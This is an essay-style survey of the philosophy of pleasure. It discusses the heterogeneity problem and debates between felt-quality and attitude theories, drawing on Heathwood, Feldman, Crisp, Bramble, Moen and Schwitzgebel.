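# What pleasure is: theories of pleasure and the heterogeneity problem

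## What a theory of pleasure has to explain

Eating a ripe peach, reading a good detective story and hearing that one's team has won are all pleasures. Philosophers use "pleasure" broadly, for any experience or state of feeling good or enjoying something, from bodily comfort to intellectual delight. A theory of pleasure should explain what makes each of these states a pleasure. It isn't obvious that one answer will work for them all, since the peach has a taste, the story holds the reader's attention, and the news of the win may bring little or no bodily sensation.

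What pleasure is and what causes it are different questions, though easily confused. Sugar, hunger and memories of other summers may all help cause someone to enjoy a peach, but a complete list of causes would still leave open what the enjoyment is. Similarly, an infection causes a fever, but the fever itself is a raised temperature. A theorist can treat the same fact as a cause of pleasure or as part of what pleasure is. When a thirsty person drinks, most people would say that replenishing the body causes the pleasure. Plato, as Wolfsdorf reads him in *Ancient and Contemporary Philosophical Conceptions of Pleasure*, thought the replenishing was part of the pleasure itself.

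English adds to the confusion because people also use "pleasures" for things that give pleasure, such as gardening or chocolate, much as they call an annoying colleague "a pain". Pleasures in that sense vary simply because many different things can please people. Someone who thinks the peach, the book and the victory all produce the same feeling can agree that these causes have nothing in common. The open question is whether the states of pleasure they produce have something in common.

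Those states vary widely. Alston (1967), in the encyclopedia article *Pleasure*, listed enjoying a game of tennis, getting satisfaction from an enemy's humiliation, having a pleasant evening, feeling good and feeling contented. Alston conceded that the enquiry assumes these have something important in common, and that this assumption could be wrong. Some philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s thought it was wrong because English speakers enjoy activities but are pleased about facts, so "pleasure" covers no single subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pleasure* contain a decent reply. In older English, people could rejoice or make merry without reference to an activity or fact, and the linguist Anna Wierzbicka has argued, using evidence from a wide range of languages, that all of them can express "feeling good". That is reason to think the topic is more than an accident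 of English grammar, but it doesn't establish that everything people describe as feeling good has a shared nature.

### Sensations, enjoyment and being pleased

Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, sorts pleasures into three categories. One is sensory pleasure, a sensation that is pleasant to the person who has it, such as one felt during a massage. Another is being pleased about a fact, such as the Red Sox having won the World Series. This is an attitude, like belief or regret, and Heathwood reports being pleased about the win while writing, without feeling any pleasant sensations. Heathwood calls this "propositional pleasure", but the more common term is "attitudinal pleasure", which covers being pleased that something is the case or taking pleasure in it.

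Enjoyment differs from both, since a person can enjoy a thing only while experiencing it in some way. In Heathwood's example, Stuart is pleased that he will soon be home. He can't enjoy being home until he arrives, though he may enjoy thinking about it.

Terence Penelhum distinguished enjoying from being pleased in more detail in the 1960s. According to Wolfsdorf's summary, enjoyment has an activity or event as its object, requires attention to it, and ends when the activity or event does. Being pleased requires knowing a fact, or at least thinking one knows it, and can continue for some time afterwards. An infant can enjoy ice cream without having any beliefs about it. A chess player who is pleased at having made the winning move must think that the move won, and may still be pleased an hour later.

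The peach gives sensory pleasure, the reader enjoys the story, and the supporter is pleased that the team won, but real episodes usually mix these kinds of pleasure. In *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies and Dietz describe someone who opens a kitchen cabinet, is pleased to see that there is coffee in it, brews a cup and then gets pleasure from drinking it. The supporter may also feel a surge of elation on hearing the score, which is much more like the pleasure of the massage than like a quiet, lasting satisfaction with the league table.

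The Red Sox case, as Heathwood describes it, may not belong on the list. People say they are "pleased with" an arrangement when they merely accept it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes, William of Ockham observed in medieval Latin that someone can be pleased in this way without taking any pleasure. If a supporter's being pleased never involves feeling good, a theorist might fairly call it approval and leave it out. But that is part of what the theories disagree about, so it would be unwise to settle it by definition at the start.

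The categories also matter for judging how much a theory has explained. Most recent writers have concentrated on sensory pleasure. An account that works well for massages and the smell of bread may not explain the supporter's pleasure, and its defenders must then either extend it or argue that being pleased is a separate phenomenon. Heathwood hopes to explain all three categories in terms of desire, but in the 2006 paper he defends this approach only for sensory pleasure.

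### Why the opposite of pleasure is not pain

Philosophers have traditionally spoken of "pleasure and pain" as opposites, but this doesn't quite fit ordinary English, in which some unpleasant sensations aren't pains. A mild itch is annoying, and people scratch to get rid of it, but as Heathwood observes, calling it painful misuses the word. Similarly, when a doctor asks about "pain or discomfort", the second word isn't redundant. Pain doesn't seem to be unpleasantness above a certain strength either, because a very mild pinprick on the forearm counts as a pain, while severe nausea does not.

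More than vocabulary depends on this, as Heathwood shows with the story of Tina, the careful torturer. Tina abducts innocent people. She makes them wear itchy wool sweaters with nothing underneath and won't let them scratch, she feeds them rotten food until they are horribly nauseous, and she holds their heads under water until they are desperate for air. What makes her careful is that she never causes anything that would strictly count as pain. (One may wonder whether the drowning stays within her rules. The sweaters and the food are enough for the argument.)

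If "pain" is read strictly, the principle that it is wrong to inflict needless pain on innocent people does not forbid anything Tina did. A utilitarian who proposed to maximise the balance of pleasure over pain, in the same strict sense, would have no suffering to count against her. Heathwood thinks that nobody who holds such views ever meant to excuse Tina, which seems right, and concludes that these views were about unpleasantness all along.

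Alston had similarly distinguished two scales. One covers bodily sensations, from intense pain to the localised pleasures of orgasm. The other runs from getting displeasure to getting pleasure, and its negative half includes feeling discontented, having a miserable time and being distressed at the sight of something. It makes sense to ask where a headache is, but not where in the body somebody enjoyed a game of tennis. Alston thought that philosophers discussing "pleasure and pain" were really concerned with the second scale.

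The opposite of pleasantness, then, is unpleasantness, which includes nausea, itching and dread as well as pain. But pain may not always be unpleasant. In *Dilemmas*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1954) noted that people occasionally say that something hurts but that they like it, or at least don't mind it. Heathwood also admits that he doesn't know what distinguishes painful sensations from other unpleasant ones.

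A theory should also explain why pleasantness and unpleasantness are opposites. Most pairs of sensations aren't opposites; to use Heathwood's example, middle C on a piano is not the opposite of some other note on a banjo. A theory can explain the opposition without putting pleasantness and unpleasantness on a single scale, like hot and cold, where more of one means less of the other. Plato thought that many emotions mix pleasure with pain, and the psychologist David Watson has argued that good and bad feeling vary independently, though other psychologists dispute this.

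### Feeling or favouring

Nearly all the accounts draw on two ideas, felt quality and attitude. The felt quality of an experience, also called its phenomenal character, is what the experience is like for the person who has it. The tastes of a peach and a lemon differ in felt quality, and so do an itch and a toothache. An attitude is a mental stance towards something, such as believing, fearing or wanting it. The attitudes that matter for pleasure are favourable ones, which philosophers often call pro-attitudes.

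Wanting is the most familiar of these, but people want things in different ways. Heathwood imagines being asked why he wants to walk into a pub. He wants to go in to order a beer, to order it so he can drink it, and to drink it so he can taste it. He has no further reason for wanting to taste it. That last desire is intrinsic, meaning that he wants the taste for its own sake and not as a means to or a sign of something else. The earlier desires are extrinsic. The distinction matters because a runner may want to feel a burning in the legs as a sign that the training is working, and nobody would infer that the burning is pleasant.

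According to the felt-quality account, experiences are pleasant because of how they feel, while the attitude account says they are pleasant because whoever has them favours them in some way. The desire account, also known as the motivational theory, is a version of the attitude account in which favouring an experience means intrinsically desiring it. Each account also extends to unpleasantness, which it explains by a bad feeling or an unfavourable attitude.

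A felt-quality theorist locates the pleasantness of the peach in the experience of eating it, and an attitude theorist locates it in the eater's attitude towards that experience. This is hard to test in everyday life, because people generally favour what feels good, so both theorists will agree that the peach is pleasant. Much of the literature therefore consists of peculiar cases involving feeling and favouring, in which one seems to occur without the other. There are other options too. Wolfsdorf points out that some pro-attitudes have a felt quality of their own, hybrid accounts make both feeling and attitude part of what pleasure is, and an older tradition connects pleasure with activity.

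### Locke's simple idea and its critics

For a long time many modern philosophers saw no great puzzle here. Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding*, written in the late seventeenth century, counted pleasure among the "simple ideas", the elements of experience that the mind receives and cannot break down into anything simpler. Delight or uneasiness accompanies almost every sensation and thought, Locke held, and words such as "satisfaction", "delight" and "happiness" stand for different degrees of one thing. In the chapter *Of Modes of Pleasure and Pain* he added that nobody can define it. One learns what pleasure is by having some. Good and evil, on the other hand, do get definitions: good is whatever tends to cause or increase pleasure or to lessen pain. By Alston's account Hume held much the same view of pleasure, as did the psychologists David Hartley and James Mill, whose work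 became the basis of the utilitarian ethics of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. (Heathwood is not sure that Bentham himself held it.)

The view lost support in the middle of the twentieth century. In the late nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick, himself a hedonist, had looked for a quality common to all pleasures and failed to find one. Ryle went further, claiming that "pleasure is not a sensation at all". Patients can tell a doctor where a pain is and whether it throbs or stabs, but doctors don't ask patients where they feel enjoyment. Someone who enjoys a conversation can time the conversation, but there is no separate enjoyment to time. Ryle suggested that enjoyment is instead a way of being engaged in an activity.

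Anscombe's *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) argues that philosophers since Locke had taken pleasure for "some sort of internal impression" and so had missed how difficult the concept is. She objected that people act for the sake of pleasure, and "no internal impression could have the consequences of pleasure". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pleasure* (2005) explains her reasoning: to say that someone did something for pleasure is to give a reason for doing it, and a momentary feeling could not supply one by itself.

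Ryle's comparison with aches counts most heavily against the view that pleasure is a bodily sensation, which Locke apparently didn't hold. He expressly included the pleasures of "rational conversation with a friend" and of study. A felt-quality theorist today can therefore accept much of Ryle's argument and still hold that pleasant experiences share some way of feeling. Anscombe's objection is harder to avoid, though it depends on a view about reasons for action that a follower of Locke need not accept. There was fairly little discussion from the mid-1970s until the late 1990s, and since then, Wolfsdorf reports, the main question has been whether pleasure is a feeling or a pro-attitude.

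Hedonism is the view that pleasure and unpleasantness alone make a life go well or badly. We cannot use it to judge how well anyone's life is going without an account of what pleasure is, and different accounts can yield different totals for the same life. Heathwood (2013) notes in *Hedonism* that if the felt-quality account is correct, hedonists must say that an experience can improve the life of someone who is completely indifferent to it.

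## The heterogeneity problem

The peach, the detective story and the news of the win seem to feel quite different from one another. This is a problem for the view that they are all pleasant because of how they feel, and philosophers call it the heterogeneity problem. Broi (2023), in *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural-Kind Approach to Pleasure*, thinks that virtually every article on pleasure from the past thirty years has mentioned it. Smuts (2011), in *The feels good theory of pleasure*, calls it the main motive for a desire account that would otherwise be highly counterintuitive.

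As an argument it goes like this:

1. If pleasures are pleasant because of how they feel, then they all feel alike in some respect.
2. People who introspect (who attend to their own experience as they have it) find no respect in which all pleasures feel alike.
3. If there were such a respect, people would find it by introspecting.
4. So pleasures are not pleasant because of how they feel.

The argument is valid. If people look for a likeness among pleasures and find none, and would have found one if it existed, then there is none. Together with the first premise, that would rule out the felt-quality account. It wouldn't prove an attitude account, but it would remove its main rival.

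One can question even the opening premise. Pallies, in *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure*, defines the felt-quality account as the view that an experience is a pleasure if and only if it has one of a certain set of felt qualities. That definition doesn't require these qualities to be alike, and Labukt (2012), in *Hedonic tone and the heterogeneity of pleasure*, is willing to accept several different hedonic tones if necessary. But someone who claimed that twenty unrelated feelings all make experiences pleasant should explain why those twenty are on the list, and similarity is the obvious explanation. Most of the dispute, though, has been about introspection.

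### From the Philebus to cold beer

In Plato's *Philebus* (12C–13B), Socrates points out that a madman gets pleasure, and that a sober person takes pleasure in being sober. Fools enjoy their foolish hopes, and the wise enjoy their wisdom. Socrates thinks only a fool would call such pleasures alike. Moen (2013), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, quotes the speech as an early denial that all pleasures share a single quality.

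According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Pleasure*, however, Socrates gave this speech to block generalisations such as the hedonist's claim that all pleasure is good. Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, replies that these pleasures come from opposite things but are not themselves opposed, and so distinguishes pleasure from its causes. Socrates answers that black and white are opposites even though both are colours. Neither reports looking inward for a shared feeling and failing to find one.

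In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick considered the view that pleasure is an indefinable quality of experience, as sweetness is. He looked for this quality in everything from "coarser" bodily enjoyments to the subtlest intellectual and emotional ones. In the passage that Pallies quotes, "the only common quality that I can find" is a relation to desire and volition, which Sidgwick expressed by the word "desirable" and included in his own definition of pleasure.

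Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a much-quoted list of pleasures. Some are bodily, such as quenching a great thirst or satisfying lust. Others come from music, from tragedies, from working out an intellectual problem, or from a parent's knowledge that their child is happy. Parfit says that such experiences "do not contain any distinctive common quality". But the list mixes different kinds of pleasure. Knowing that one's child is happy is an attitudinal pleasure, so a felt-quality account of only sensory pleasures need not cover it.

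Fred Feldman's examples are harder to avoid in this way. In a 1988 article that Broi quotes, Feldman raised the problem for sensory pleasures alone. A man on a beach enjoys the smell of fresh, salty air and the warmth all over his body. Both sensations are pleasant, but they seem to have very little in common as experiences. Feldman has also compared the "warm, dry, slightly drowsy" pleasure of sunbathing with the cool, wet, invigorating pleasure of drinking a cold beer on a hot day, and concluded that they do not feel at all alike.

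The adjectives in the beer comparison are a little unfair to felt-quality theorists, who think the two experiences are alike in being pleasant. "Warm" and "cool" describe other ways the sensations differ, and those differences can't refute that claim.

Christine Korsgaard makes the parallel case for pains. She argues that if painfulness lay in the character of the sensations, nobody could explain the belief that physical pain has something in common with grief, rage and disappointment. Physical pains also differ from one another, and she asks what nausea, migraine, menstrual cramps, pinpricks and pinches share. The same question applies to unpleasantness in general, so a felt-quality theorist has to find a likeness among bad experiences as well as among good ones.

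### A common ingredient or a likeness

These writers don't all deny the same thing. When Parfit says that pleasures do not "contain" a common quality, he seems to mean that they share no ingredient. Feldman's claim that they are "not at all alike" is much stronger, because things can be alike without sharing an ingredient. Pallies gives the example of vividness. Seeing a vivid green resembles seeing a vivid red, but not because each experience contains a sensation of vividness alongside the colour.

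The argument needs the stronger claim, that pleasures don't feel alike in any respect. Its opening premise requires only that they feel alike in some respect, so showing that they lack a common ingredient isn't enough. According to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume, for example, allowed that pleasures may be "very different" as long as they have a "distant resemblance" that lets people apply one abstract term to them.

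The case against pleasure being a separate ingredient of experience is fairly good, since few people claim they can attend to the pleasure in a mouthful of peach and ignore the taste. The evidence against any felt likeness among pleasures is much weaker, because introspective reports conflict. Moen, quoted by Broi, thinks that eating ice cream, feeling loved and reading an exciting detective story do share something, "perhaps a certain kind of positive buzz". But David Bain and Michael Brady treat the lack of a common felt quality as a fact that any good theory of pleasure should explain. Labukt tried to settle the matter by introspection, but his results were inconclusive.

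Philosophers who reject the felt-quality account differ in how much they claim. Pallies and Dietz collect several of their statements. Thomas Carson says only that a common quality is "not obvious" and that he, like many others, can't find one by introspection. David Sobel says that a great many philosophers have "introspected in vain" for whatever unites a warm bubble bath, winning a tense tennis match and sexual excitement. Carson and Sobel are reporting failed searches, whereas Parfit flatly denies that there is a common quality. His denial is justified only if the searches would have found such a quality had there been one.

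If some people find a likeness, as Moen reports he does, then premise 2 is false as it stands. Its defender can say that Moen has mistaken something else for a shared feeling, perhaps the fact that he likes all three experiences. That may well be right, but then introspection has misled a careful philosopher about whether his pleasures share a feeling, and premise 3 depends on introspection being reliable about this.

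### How reliable introspection is

Psychologists had a similar disagreement earlier, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when many of them used introspection as a laboratory method and trained observers to report their experiences. According to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued over whether feelings such as pleasantness differ from sensations. Some identified the feelings with particular bodily sensations. They never agreed on whether pleasure has one feel, many or none.

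Lack of practice does not easily explain the disagreement in the laboratories, because the introspectors there were trained. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, notes that Edward Titchener, among the fiercest advocates of introspective training, also thought that people mostly introspect badly. However, some disagreements may have causes other than faulty introspection. Broi mentions Tim Bayne and Maja Spener's suggestion that some arise because people use words differently or bring different expectations to the task. People's pleasures may also really differ. Neither possibility much supports the idea that a quality common to all pleasures would be obvious to anyone who introspected.

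Schwitzgebel thinks people make gross errors about their current experience even when they reflect carefully. In one of his examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again. He denies it, then sincerely tries to check, and still finds no anger. He concludes that his wife was right, because she reads his face better than he introspects, and that there was plenty of angry feeling for him to discover.

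He also asks whether joy is sometimes in the head, sometimes more visceral, sometimes a thrill and sometimes an expansiveness, or whether it has a single core that is always the same. This question is very close to the heterogeneity problem. He suspects that most people can't answer it nearly as confidently as they could say how many wheels a car has.

The story about the dishes is weaker evidence than it first appears. The husband may have been angry only in the sense of being ready to snap, with no angry feeling to miss. Schwitzgebel doubts that this explains every such case. But he concedes that his self-image and lack of calm made the conditions less than ideal, and that he has "no tidy account" to dispel the worry that emotion is an unusually difficult case. A philosopher comparing the pleasures of a bath and a beer is calm, by contrast, but may have a theory to defend.

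Schwitzgebel's example from vision avoids some of these difficulties. Most people think they see a fairly large part of a desk clearly at any one moment. But if they look straight ahead and slowly move a playing card in from the side at arm's length, it has to come very close to the centre before they can tell a jack from a queen. Sharp vision covers only one or two degrees, about the width of a thumbnail at that distance. Schwitzgebel admits that being able to read a card isn't the same as having a clear visual experience. But he plausibly suggests that people make the mistake because, when they wonder whether some part of the scene is clear, they look at it and so always find that it is.

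Checking for pleasure may make the feeling harder to find. Psychologists have long thought that concentrating on specific information competes with feeling. The Stanford entry *Pleasure* connects this idea with research by Marcus Raichle and his collaborators, who found that demanding tasks typically reduce patterns of brain activity that occur at rest. Those patterns may include representations of how good or bad one currently feels. If they do, and if trying to introspect is itself a demanding task, then someone who listens hard for the pleasure in a piece of music may become less aware of it. Both conditions are conjectures. The brain studies show that activity falls during tasks, but they don't show that looking for pleasure makes people less aware of it.

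A more ordinary difficulty is that people must rely on memory to compare pleasures they rarely have at the same time, such as taking a bubble bath and winning a tennis match. Smuts argues that it is unreasonable to expect people to identify a common feature among experiences they can't recall in any detail. This argument doesn't apply to Feldman's beach example, though, because the man experiences the warmth and the sea air at the same time.

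### When fallibility becomes an excuse

A failed search is good evidence that something is absent only if the search would probably have found it. A glance around the kitchen can rule out an elephant, but not a mouse. Introspection does seem to work for conspicuous things. Schwitzgebel grants that a person looking at a bright red object nearby, in good light, can hardly be wrong in judging that they are experiencing red. If all pleasures shared a feeling that distinctive, somebody would surely have pointed it out by now, and philosophers would no longer be arguing about whether it exists. Sidgwick's failure to find a common feeling is therefore decent evidence against a conspicuous one, but much weaker evidence against a faint or diffuse likeness.

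The same doubts apply to people who say they do find a common feeling. Moen's "positive buzz" is also an introspective report, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss Sidgwick's report as unreliable and then rely on Moen's. The fallibility of introspection therefore weakens an objection to the felt-quality account but gives no reason to believe the account. Labukt claims only that there is "no clear introspective or scientific evidence" that pleasures lack a shared quality, and that seems right.

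In the story about the dishes, the wife had other evidence of her husband's anger because she could see his face. An appeal to unnoticed feelings becomes an excuse when the only reason to posit them is that the theory needs them. Broi makes this complaint about Ben Bramble's suggestion that a pleasant feeling is scattered through experience in almost imperceptible amounts. The assumptions about where these feelings occur and why nobody can single them out have no independent support, so they seem arbitrary. It is also hard to think of an introspective report that would count against them.

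There is also a limit to how hidden the quality can be. Broi points out that people usually know whether an experience is pleasant, and often which of two is more pleasant. If a felt quality makes experiences pleasant, people are presumably responding to it when they make these judgements. A theorist who says that nobody can notice the quality at all then has to explain how people make them.

A better reply is that people do notice the quality but can't pick it out from the rest of the experience, just as someone may recognise a friend's voice at once but be unable to say what is distinctive about it.

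### Whether the quality has to be isolatable

Jolly Cheong (2026) argued in a conference talk that the heterogeneity problem gets most of its force from what Cheong calls the isolatability requirement. Under this requirement, people must be able to isolate any felt quality that makes experiences pleasant, which Broi explains as focusing attention on it alone. Cheong rejects the requirement because it treats the quality too much like a sensation. People can attend to an itch and ignore the chair they are sitting on, but that is no reason to expect that they can isolate pleasantness in the same way.

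Cheong thinks that felt-quality theorists of both main kinds can reject the requirement. Those who believe in hedonic tone could easily do so, because a general way of feeling good might be inseparable from the experiences that have it, just as nobody can listen to the loudness of a trumpet without hearing the trumpet. But others hold that every pleasure involves one distinctive feeling, which sounds like something people should be able to single out.

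Two of Broi's examples help them. The flavour of a strawberry combines taste and smell, but people can't separate the two just by attending to it. People who gradually lose their sense of smell tend to notice first that they can't taste things properly. Similarly, many inexperienced listeners can't pick out the notes in a chord, although the notes contribute to what they hear.

These examples show that an experience can have parts that the person having it cannot isolate. But in both cases there is another way to discover the parts. Losing the sense of smell changes the flavour, and a trained musician can distinguish the notes. For pleasantness, the closest equivalent may be to keep the food the same and change how hungry the eater is. *Pleasure* notes that people may enjoy a sensation less on some occasions, or not at all, while its sensory quality and intensity stay much the same, and that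 how pleasant a taste is depends partly on how well fed they are. The last mouthfuls of a large meal, for example, are less pleasant than the first. That is a reason to distinguish pleasantness from taste, but an attitude theorist can say that the diner has simply stopped wanting the taste.

Cheong concludes that without the requirement the problem loses "much of its force". It is reasonable to say "much" rather than "all", because people can compare two experiences without isolating anything in either. The man on Feldman's beach can ask whether the warmth and the smell of the sea resemble each other in a way that neither resembles the pressure of his towel. If he finds that they don't, pointing out that the common quality can't be isolated doesn't solve the problem.

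Many people would answer that the warmth and the smell both feel good, while the towel doesn't feel like much. An attitude theorist will suspect that "feels good" just expresses people's liking for the two sensations, while a felt-quality theorist will take it to describe how the sensations feel. Examining the experiences more closely probably wouldn't settle which reading is right.

Lin (2020), in *Attitudinal and Phenomenological Theories of Pleasure*, agrees with Smuts that the heterogeneity problem is not compelling. He holds that existing solutions fail against one especially serious version of it, but argues that even this version does not undermine felt-quality accounts. He also proposes a way to reconcile felt-quality and attitudinal accounts, on which experiences can be pleasures both because of how they feel and because of how their subjects favour them, as long as the favouring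 attitude itself feels a certain way. What pleasures have in common might then be something like a feeling of being drawn to what one is enjoying.

Pallies and Dietz take Lin to think that introspection counts against a shared feeling of pleasure but not against a shared feeling of attraction. They find this implausible. When they consider riding rollercoasters, eating delicious food and laughing with friends, they are unsure whether they detect any common feeling, and attraction seems to them at least as hard to detect as pleasure. Their doubt seems fair, since a reader absorbed in a detective story may be no more aware of feeling attracted to the book than of feeling pleasure. If so, an attitude account that treats the attitude as something people feel has a heterogeneity problem too.

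## Pleasure as a felt quality

Even if introspection can't rule out a felt likeness among pleasures, someone who believes in one should be able to say what sort of likeness it is. Felt-quality theorists have given several answers. They are drawn to the account because pleasantness and unpleasantness seem to be part of experiences themselves. Heathwood defends the desire account, but in a review of Roger Crisp's *Reasons and the Good* he admits that this impression is strong. When someone steps barefoot on a tack, he says, it can seem incredible that the feeling is painful only because of an attitude the person happens to take towards it. Pleasures can give the same impression, as when someone walks past a garden, suddenly smells jasmine, and finds the smell pleasant before having time to take any view of it.

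### A feeling of pleasure itself

In the simplest version of this view, pleasure is one particular sensation. Feldman, in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, ascribes this version to "Moore and many others" (G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* appeared in 1903). He describes the supposed sensation as indefinable and the same whenever it occurs, but he thinks "there simply is no such feeling". Pallies is more cautious in *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure*, saying that Moore possibly thought all pleasures feel exactly alike, but that no contemporary philosopher does. It's easy to see why, since enjoying a massage doesn't feel exactly like enjoying a good joke.

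A more believable version makes the feeling one part of a pleasant experience, so someone eating a peach has both the taste and the pleasure. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Moen finds a view of this kind in Bentham and calls it "split experience theory". He pictures an inner "hedonometer" on which tastes, sounds and thoughts would all raise or lower a single level of pleasure, just as sunbeams, boiling water and ice cubes all change the single reading on a thermometer. If this were right, the heterogeneity problem would disappear, because all the variety would be in the rest of the experience.

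But pleasant and unpleasant experiences don't seem to come in two parts. Moen reports Stuart Rachels's point that a jammed finger feels like one thing, pain in the finger, rather than a neutral sensation there plus a general drop in how good one feels. Alston argued that a separate feeling of pleasure ought to compete for attention with whatever one is enjoying, yet the more people enjoy what they are doing, the more absorbed in it they tend to be. Moen also suggests eating chocolate while pinching a finger. He reports feeling mild pleasure and mild pain at once, in different areas of his experience, which is hard to explain if all pleasures and pains combine into a single overall level.

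These are good objections to a feeling that merely occurs alongside the rest of an experience. Ben Bramble, the main recent defender of a distinctive feeling of pleasure, agrees, and argues in *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being* that any such feeling must permeate pleasant experiences. He also thinks critics misdescribe the theory when they say that pleasant experiences cause the feeling. In his view, a pleasant experience must contain it. If eating a peach on Monday somehow caused the feeling on Tuesday, that wouldn't make eating the peach pleasant.

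Bramble holds that the feeling comes in the scattered, almost imperceptible amounts that Broi objects to, and in places that are hard to attend to. If two people listen to the same piece by Bach and only one enjoys it, then on this view the feeling runs all through that listener's experience and is missing from the other's. Sunbathing and drinking a cold beer both contain a great deal of the feeling, but in different patterns, which change as each experience goes on. This is supposed to explain why Feldman found nothing in common between the two when he compared them.

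If Bramble is right, people who look for a common feeling should fail to find it, as most do. But Broi objects that nothing independent supports the claim that the feeling is scattered through experience, and that objection still needs an answer.

Bramble suggests thinking of an orgasm as the feeling of pleasure in a large quantity, delivered all at once, and of stubbing a toe as the unpleasant feeling delivered in much the same way. He also mentions euphoria and "just plain feeling good", and can't imagine what would be left of these experiences without the pleasure. If he is right, people sometimes have the feeling of pleasure more or less on its own.

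But if people know the feeling of pleasure from orgasm, it is more puzzling that they don't recognise it elsewhere. Someone who knows the taste of salt can usually find it both in soup and on chips. Similarly, anyone who knows the feeling of pleasure should find at least a trace of it in an enjoyable hour with a philosophy paper, yet few people report this. Perhaps the trace is too faint to recognise, but it must still be strong enough for the reader to know from it that the hour was enjoyable.

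Bramble's best reply is probably that people notice the overall effect, a sort of brightening, without recognising what produces it, just as a newspaper photograph looks grey even though nobody notices the dots. This seems possible, but if people notice only the brightening, it's not clear why one should believe that unnoticed feelings produce it.

### Loudness and colour

Most felt-quality theorists think that pleasures share a hedonic tone, not a separate feeling, and they usually explain this by comparison. Shelly Kagan suggested in 1992 that pleasantness might be related to experiences as loudness is to sounds. A symphony, falling rain and a chirping bird sound very different, but people can still rank them by loudness. Loudness is a dimension along which sounds vary, not an extra sound that accompanies them. Hiking, listening to music and reading philosophy might similarly vary in pleasantness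 while differing in almost every other way.

Bramble thinks the comparison fails because an experience can continue after losing all its pleasantness. A person who enjoys sitting in the park and then grows bored still has the experience of sitting in the park, whereas a listener no longer hears a tune once its volume is turned all the way down.

He is right about loudness, but this affects Kagan's view less than he thinks. Some dimensions of an experience can fall to zero without the experience ending. A television with its colour turned all the way down still shows a grey picture, and pleasantness could be like the strength of the colour. Kagan's comparison has one misleading feature, but his main point, that very different experiences can vary along one dimension, doesn't depend on that feature.

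Crisp prefers to compare pleasures to colours. Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, uses the name "internalism" for the view that enjoyment has a special "feeling tone". In *Reasons and the Good* he defends a version of it that relies on the distinction between determinables and determinates. A determinable is a general property, such as being coloured, and its determinates are the specific ways of having it, such as being red or being blue. Being a bachelor is being a man plus being unmarried, but there is no further property that can be added to being coloured to get being red. Crisp thinks that the warm feeling of sunbathing and the cool, sweet feeling of drinking lemonade are two specific ways of being enjoyable, just as red and blue are both colours though there is nothing bluish about red. On his view, people who raise the heterogeneity problem mistakenly consider only the determinates.

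Bramble objects that colours all belong to one sense. He thinks seeing a rainbow is like seeing a red phone box, and unlike hearing a jackhammer, only because the first two are visual experiences. If Crisp means to compare experiences of particular shades, Bramble adds, these are alike in being the forms visual experience has to take. Neither similarity can be a model for pleasures, because people get pleasure through every sense and through emotions as well.

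This shows that Crisp can't explain the likeness among pleasures as one might explain the likeness among colours, but it doesn't show that experiences of different senses can't feel alike. A dazzling light, a deafening bang and an overpowering smell are all intense, and it is natural to say that they feel alike in that respect. If experiences of different senses can share intensity, they could share pleasantness too.

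A more serious difficulty, according to Heathwood, is that Crisp never says why these particular feelings are the enjoyable ones. It seems reasonable to ask why basking in the sun is enjoyable, or why sweet tastes are enjoyable and bitter ones are not, whereas nobody expects much of an answer to why red is a colour.

Heathwood's question may be appealing partly because it is ambiguous. People who ask why sweet tastes are enjoyable often want to know the cause, which a felt-quality theorist can leave to biology. But if they want to know what the enjoyableness consists in, Crisp has to answer that it consists in nothing further. Every account leaves something unexplained, and it's not obvious that enjoyableness is a bad thing to leave unexplained. Still, the desire account offers more of an explanation here, which counts somewhat in its favour.

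The colour comparison also has trouble explaining changes in taste. Heathwood imagines a professional wine taster who no longer enjoys the wine by the hundredth sip but still classifies it correctly. If the taste sensation is enjoyable in the way that red is coloured, then a taster who has stopped enjoying the wine must be having a different sensation, and ought to start making mistakes. Similarly, the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard is horrible to many people but doesn't bother others. Heathwood finds it hard to believe that one group is wrong about how unpleasant the sound is.

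A felt-quality theorist needn't say that either group is wrong, because the same sound may produce different experiences in different people. The taster is a harder case. The theorist can reply that the hundredth sip does feel different, but not in the respects that matter for classifying wine. This means the flavour can stay the same while its pleasantness changes. Loudness can vary in this way, since a trumpet can play the same note loudly or softly, but red can't stop being a colour. Kagan's comparison with loudness therefore seems better than the comparison with colour, despite Bramble's worries about the zero point.

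Smuts holds that pleasurable experiences are those that feel good, and he admits that this is "not an illuminating suggestion". He speaks of the "warm glow" of pleasant experiences and their "enticing hum", but these are only metaphors. Bramble has trouble assessing the proposal because he doesn't really understand it. Moen is more sympathetic and agrees that explanation may have to end at pleasure. But he thinks Smuts is in effect telling people to look or feel for themselves, which won't persuade anyone who has already done so and found nothing.

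It would be unfair to reject the view just because it offers no definition, since nobody can define the look of red either. The difference is that people with normal sight agree about red. Heathwood also doubts that "feels good" applies to every pleasure, since someone may greatly enjoy watching a drama unfold without it being correct to say that watching it feels good. English speakers probably do reserve the phrase for things like massages and warm baths, but that may be a fact about how they use the phrase rather than about pleasure. Someone who leaves the theatre delighted would presumably not say that the evening felt like nothing in particular.

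### One dimension with two directions

Moen's own view, which he calls dimensionalism, is that pleasure and unpleasantness are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences can vary. He is close to Kagan but pays more attention to the negative side. In his example of eating bread, the first four slices are pleasant, the fifth and sixth are neutral, and eating more after the seventh is unpleasant. The eater's experience gets steadily worse, passing through a neutral point, and doesn't seem to switch from one sort of feeling to an unrelated one.

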